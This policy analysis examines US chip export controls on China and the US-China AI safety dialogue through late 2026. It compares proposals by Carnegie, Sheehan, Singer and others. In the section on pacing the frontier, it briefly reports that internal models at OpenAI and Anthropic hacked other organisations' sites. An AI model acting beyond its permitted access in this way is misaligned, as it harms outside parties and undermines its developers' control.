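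Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much total AI compute as China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, about three times as many, without counting the better quality of American chips. The United States would probably have led without any controls, since its companies design the best chips and spend heavily on them. But the Institute for Progress estimated that, without export restrictions, China would probably buy more than two million H200s in a year, reducing the American lead to between 1.2 and 5 times. Even the top of that range is about half the current lead, so a large part of the lead seems to depend on the controls.

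The controls' contribution to Chinese self-reliance is harder to judge. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says they "supercharged" it. Phillips-Robins points out that China's plan for a domestic supply chain is much older than the restrictions on AI chips. Beijing launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, according to the newsletter AI Central, but it was the third such national fund. In Sheehan's account, Chinese factories and toolmakers lacked good Chinese customers more than they lacked money, and the controls supplied those customers by cutting Chinese buyers off from foreign alternatives.

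Beijing's behaviour since 2025 complicates this explanation. When Washington allowed the H20 back on sale, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. If Beijing had pursued self-reliance only because it had no choice, it would have let them buy the chip. But Washington's reversals over the H20 gave China a good reason not to depend on it. The controls probably sped up an existing plan for self-reliance and made it harder to reverse.

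*Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* sets 2032 as the end of the next stage. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with those that Western countries coordinated against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. It finds that Chinese firms are obtaining banned technology, absorbing it and innovating with it, which gives some reason to expect the bet to weaken.

### When Washington loosened the controls

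Bateman had argued in April 2022 that American politicians find technology restrictions very hard to lift. BIS kept adding new rules on chips and equipment until January 2025, which supported his argument. Trump then allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200. David Feith of the Hudson Institute points out that the H20 decision came in July 2025, the same month that the White House's AI Action Plan called for denying advanced compute to adversaries.

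Nvidia's influence helps explain the change. Bateman had expected decoupling to weaken the companies that lobby for trade, but Nvidia had grown very rich in other markets and still wanted its Chinese customers back. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how Nvidia, once the main target of the controls, became the main influence on them. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, and four days later Nvidia said it would reapply for licences to sell the H20.

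Other controls have tightened. BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, and Congress may soon ban sales of Blackwell chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. A ban by Congress would support Bateman's expectation that legislators would make restrictions permanent, though he underestimated how easily a president could relax them. His October forecast of continued decoupling has also been fairly accurate, but he attributed decoupling mainly to the attitude in Washington, and by 2025 much of the pressure came from Beijing.

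His complaint about allies has also been only partly borne out. CSIS's *Export Control* called it surprising that the Biden administration had announced the rules without first getting Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan to agree. The Dutch and Japanese governments later did restrict chipmaking equipment. Phillips-Robins fears that the H200 decision will make further help harder to get, because Washington asked these countries to accept economic losses for security and then allowed sales of American chips. He would like the Netherlands to stop all sales to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than its extreme ultraviolet ones, but doubts that the Dutch government will want to.

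### Later Carnegie proposals

Alasdair Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on chips and export controls from 2023 to 2025 before joining Carnegie. In December 2025 he criticised the H200 decision but thought its effects would depend mostly on how many chips the administration sold. He expected a few hundred thousand to leave the American lead largely intact, partly because they would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented, but he thought several million could transform the competition.

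He suggested granting licences slowly and withholding each one until Beijing made progress on another American goal, such as rare earth shipments or trade cooperation. The administration had done something similar in the Middle East, where it promised millions of chips in May 2025 and approved only 35,000 six months later. Bateman would have forbidden most such bargaining. Sullivan opposes it altogether and told The Wire China that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

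In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and his colleague Noah Tan proposed a more permanent arrangement. Nvidia could sell China chips only as good as the best that Chinese companies can make in commercial quantities, and sales would be limited so that America's total compute stayed about eight or nine times China's. If the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 10, a ratio of 8 to 1 would let China reach 12.5, so domestic production, smuggling and legal imports together could add 2.5 units. Every chip Huawei made would reduce the number Nvidia could sell, though improvements in Huawei's chips would allow Nvidia to sell better ones. The policy would also require a reliable estimate of China's compute, and nobody seems to have one, given the disagreement over Huawei's output.

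They consider the January 2026 rule too generous because it might allow as many as two million H200 sales. CNAS estimated about 890,000 by counting only the chips on which the government collects its 25 percent charge, and the equivalent of 2.3 million by counting every chip newly allowed. Even the lower number of chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*.

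The proposal partly returns to Bateman's policy of April 2022, which would have denied China only the most advanced chips. But Phillips-Robins and Tan compare a chip with what China can make, so they would deny China some chips that are considered ordinary in America. They also see a large lead in compute as a strategic asset worth preserving for its own sake, whereas Bateman doubted that any lead in AI would last.

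Tan's article on cloud compute returns to Sheehan's trade-off. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech had rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent had signed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese provider. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that such rentals could raise China's compute by at least 60 percent in 2026. Tan accepts that banning the sale of a chip while allowing its rental makes little sense, and he thinks Washington will eventually have to restrict access. But he warns that Washington can use this measure only once. Using it early would give up future leverage, encourage Chinese self-reliance and invite retaliation from a country that makes 93 percent of the world's magnets. American intelligence agencies might also lose sight of what Chinese developers are doing on American-owned servers.

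He recommended examining licences only for clusters large enough to train a leading model. BIS went much further in November 2026. Its threshold of roughly 760 H200s would cover a cluster like INF Tech's, which Tan considered far too small to train such a model from scratch. He and Phillips-Robins both see the controls as a source of leverage over China, but neither proposes using that leverage to get commitments on AI safety.

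## 2023 to 2026: Sheehan and Singer on Chinese AI safety and the terms for talks

In January 2023, three months after the chip controls, Sheehan, Kerry and Meltzer (2023) argued in *Can Democracies Cooperate with China on AI Research?* that measures to deal with China would work better if countries coordinated them. The question then was about research ties. It was harder to discuss whether the US and Chinese governments could work together on the dangers of AI, because few people outside China knew whether its scientists or leaders worried about those dangers.

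### Who changed position in China

By August 2024 Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, saw mounting evidence of concern in China about catastrophic risks from very advanced AI systems. He found it first among scientists. Wen Gao, who runs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper in 2021 about a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people, and warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Others in the West had made the same argument for years, but Gao is the only scientist who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined Western colleagues in warning of human extinction and asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

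Sheehan takes these statements seriously because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and company executives have less influence over AI policy in China than in Washington. Some of the scientists disagreed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Yao wanted to urgently shift research towards safety.

The Party's own views are harder to determine, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Its leaders had long said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and seem to have meant national control over the technology. In July 2024 a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system to oversee AI safety. This was listed in the meeting's text alongside food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content was covered in another section. Sheehan inferred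 from this that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but he couldn't tell which ones.

An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy but nothing specific about catastrophic risks. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology", and Sheehan cites it as the more explicit sign. Its author was an official in Jiangsu province, so the article is weak evidence of what the national leadership meant.

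### A safety institute that doesn't test models

That detail about the author comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Sheehan had written that a new institution would be a stronger signal than more statements. China got one in February 2025, when the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched it during an AI summit in Paris. They described it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had created in 2023.

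Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews to trace its origins. The British and American institutes gave Chinese experts a model and a reason to want a counterpart. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The role went to a coalition of existing organisations, so the government did not have to choose among them. The coalition uses a Tsinghua University address and telephone number, and many of its best-known figures, including Yao, come from Tsinghua.

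The British and American institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. CnAISDA doesn't appear to do this itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues believe the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but suspect the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. The association is therefore good evidence of what an influential group of scientists and former officials thinks, but much weaker evidence of the Party's views.

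Later signs were somewhat better. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan writes that a Chinese standards roadmap showed growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and losing control of AI. The Shanghai laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. But in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models.

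Economic growth has also competed with safety throughout. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe policy as cycling between control and growth, depending on how China sees its economy and technological position. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. If policy does follow these perceptions, the chip controls might weaken Chinese interest in safety by making the country feel further behind, even if no one in Beijing intends to retaliate. Chinese work on safety grew while the controls were in force, so any such effect can't have been overwhelming.

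### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks failed because the two sides had different expectations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

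Other accounts differ on the meeting's subject and results. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI. They also trace it to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and a Tsinghua centre had run since 2019, which makes the presence of foreign policy experts less surprising. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with leading to an agreement later in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

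Neither account describes the delegations, so they don't contradict Singer on who attended. The nuclear agreement counts against his verdict that Geneva achieved nothing meaningful, though it came months later and had little to do with the technical discussion the Americans had wanted. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, discussed another round when he visited China that August, but the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years.

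### Singer's proposal: extreme risks and how to test for them

In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), Singer had already called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between Britain and China. On 13 May 2026, the day before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, he argued that the United States should try again to work with China on it. American models had begun to find software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Criminals could use a model from either country against people in both.

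He would restrict the talks to extreme risks and begin with how to test for them. Car makers crash-test cars before selling them, but AI testing has few common standards, and models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. The two sides could compare, for example, how they organise "red teams", people who try to provoke faults in a model so that its developer can fix them.

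Singer also wants firm limits on what the two sides share. Neither should reveal the prompts it uses to get sensitive data out of a model, or the specialist knowledge of fields such as biology that it feeds into models. The US government should consult the leading AI companies to avoid giving away secrets, but remember that these companies have their own interests.

In 2026, some Chinese experts had a similar meeting in mind. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" that week, and suggested technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She doesn't speak for the government.

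### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

In July, after the Beijing summit produced an agreement to start a dialogue, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) set out a fuller theory of what the dialogue could achieve. In what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country keeps developing AI and also reduces the risks, because it thinks its own security requires this whatever the other does. The most important decisions therefore happen inside each country, and diplomacy can only help governments and companies make better ones.

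The United States and China could first exchange methods for making AI safe. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so Sheehan thinks it is more important for both countries to get better at building it safely than to do the same things. They could share warnings of new threats and ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape human control. Officials would discuss the sensitive subjects, and experts from outside government could discuss the rest in Track II dialogues. The United States leads in technical safety research, but he thinks it could learn from China's experience of regulating AI, including its compulsory registration and testing of models, without copying its censorship.

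Sharing AI safety techniques with China could help a rival build stronger AI, so Sheehan proposes sharing those that improve safety far more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. He had cited a precedent in 2024, noting that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

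This is harder than it looks from the numbers, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is and officials would have to guess which side of the line a technique falls on. Testing is especially awkward, because someone who can recognise a good answer about making a pathogen already knows a lot about making one. Sheehan admits that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and would keep to general discussion of testing if the details seemed too risky. Singer's ban on sharing biological knowledge gives officials a clearer rule, but it leaves out some of what they most need to know.

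The other purpose of the dialogue is for each side to find out what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none and may race harder. Sheehan thinks American officials can tell from a long technical conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which helps in predicting what China will do. He doesn't expect the Americans to believe Chinese assurances. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He accepts that all this might not be enough if the technology develops badly.

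### What the official dialogue had agreed by December 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They took place in September, when he met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

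Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders had finished their meetings without a formal agreement on AI. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

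On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This is close to what Singer had asked for in May. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment appears to extend the 2024 nuclear agreement to other weapons, but "involved" could cover anything from a commander's careful decision to a press of a button.

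By early December, the dialogue had a channel on paper, an expected exchange on testing and a broad principle about military AI. That was more than the Geneva talks produced directly, and about as modest as Sheehan thought it should be. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Singer and Sheehan both oppose a chips-for-safety bargain. Singer says only that the United States should reject it in 2026 as it did in 2024. Sheehan argues that AI safety is a complicated, changing problem, and that a country that works on it as a "half-hearted concession" to another will make little progress. If Chinese officials want only to bargain, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

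This is convincing for work that depends on effort and judgement, because a laboratory that tests its models only to satisfy a foreign government can choose easy tests. It is less convincing for things that outsiders can observe. If China grudgingly promised not to publish any model that fails a test of whether it can help with biological weapons, other countries could at least see which models Chinese companies released and test those themselves. Arms control has worked this way, with rivals checking each other's promises even though neither side made them out of goodwill.

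Sheehan's own theory provides a better argument against the trade. If China will reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, Washington doesn't need to give it chips in return, and offering them would give Beijing a reason to delay safety work until it got good terms. China would also keep the chips if it later broke its promise, and its developers would have more computing power for the systems that worry people.

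The chips now on offer may not win many concessions from Beijing. Chinese authorities spent much of 2026 keeping Nvidia's H200 out of the country, and Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders". Beijing seems to care more about avoiding new US restrictions, as CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggested in May.

China can still raise chip controls even if the United States refuses to bargain over them. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as a list of Chinese conditions. It called for a distinction between genuine security threats and "what is merely technological competition", and for American rules to bind American companies first. The first condition could help define a narrow agenda, but China could also use it to argue that chip controls are a matter of competition and should be lifted. Cai Cuihong,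 a scholar at Fudan University, similarly wrote that AI security shouldn't become a justification for restricting cloud services or open-source models.

The American side has also mixed the subjects. Bessent and He negotiate on trade, and their teams held the AI talks alongside trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Singer had complained that China sent the wrong experts to Geneva, and in September economic officials led the discussion for both countries.

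Even so, the subjects remained separate in November. On the 16th the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on remote access to chips. They took effect on the 19th, the day Xi met Trump and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the principle on military AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute. Beijing had evidently not made lifting the controls a condition for every agreement on AI.

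But neither side gave up much in that agreement. A promise to hold back a dangerous model or slow development would affect who wins the competition, so China would have a much stronger reason to ask for something in return.

### Those who want more, and those who want less

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, wanted the dialogue to discuss that. It published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) before the September talks. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had then signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast AI development becomes automated.

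The think tank proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Within weeks, Washington and Beijing agreed to something like the emergency line. They have made less progress on pacing. Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

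The Center for American Progress agrees with Sheehan that the two countries can cooperate from self-interest without trusting each other. They disagree about how much cooperation self-interest will produce. A government has good reasons to test its own companies' models whatever its rival does. It has much less reason to slow them down alone, since it would bear the burden and the other country might move ahead. Each country might prefer that both slow down, yet keep going anyway, which is more or less what Bessent described. Sheehan's approach suits testing, but slower development, if the world needs it, will probably require the binding agreements that he treats as a bonus.

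Sceptics doubt that talks can achieve even modest goals. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a general analysis of the Beijing summit by a conservative think tank, predicts that future meetings will limit risks and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. Sheehan could accept most of that. A harder objection for him is that talks reveal more about what people know than about what they do. CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad, and its scientists could easily persuade American visitors that they understand the risks even if Chinese companies were releasing models without serious testing.

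Former US officials defend the talks on different grounds in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They see the dialogue as a source of information about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China will also learn about American ones, so the benefit depends on which side reveals less.

Sheehan called binding agreements on advanced AI "a long shot" in 2024. His 2026 proposal and Singer's include no inspections, and neither treats the chip controls as groundwork for an international compute regime. Exchanges about testing don't need such a regime. But Anthropic has said it wants a "verifiable" way for the industry to coordinate its pace, and a government that promised to slow down would have to show that no hidden data centre was continuing the work. Inspectors would probably need the same information about chips that the United States needs to enforce its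 export controls, so an agreement to slow development would be much harder to separate from the chip dispute than anything the two governments have agreed so far.
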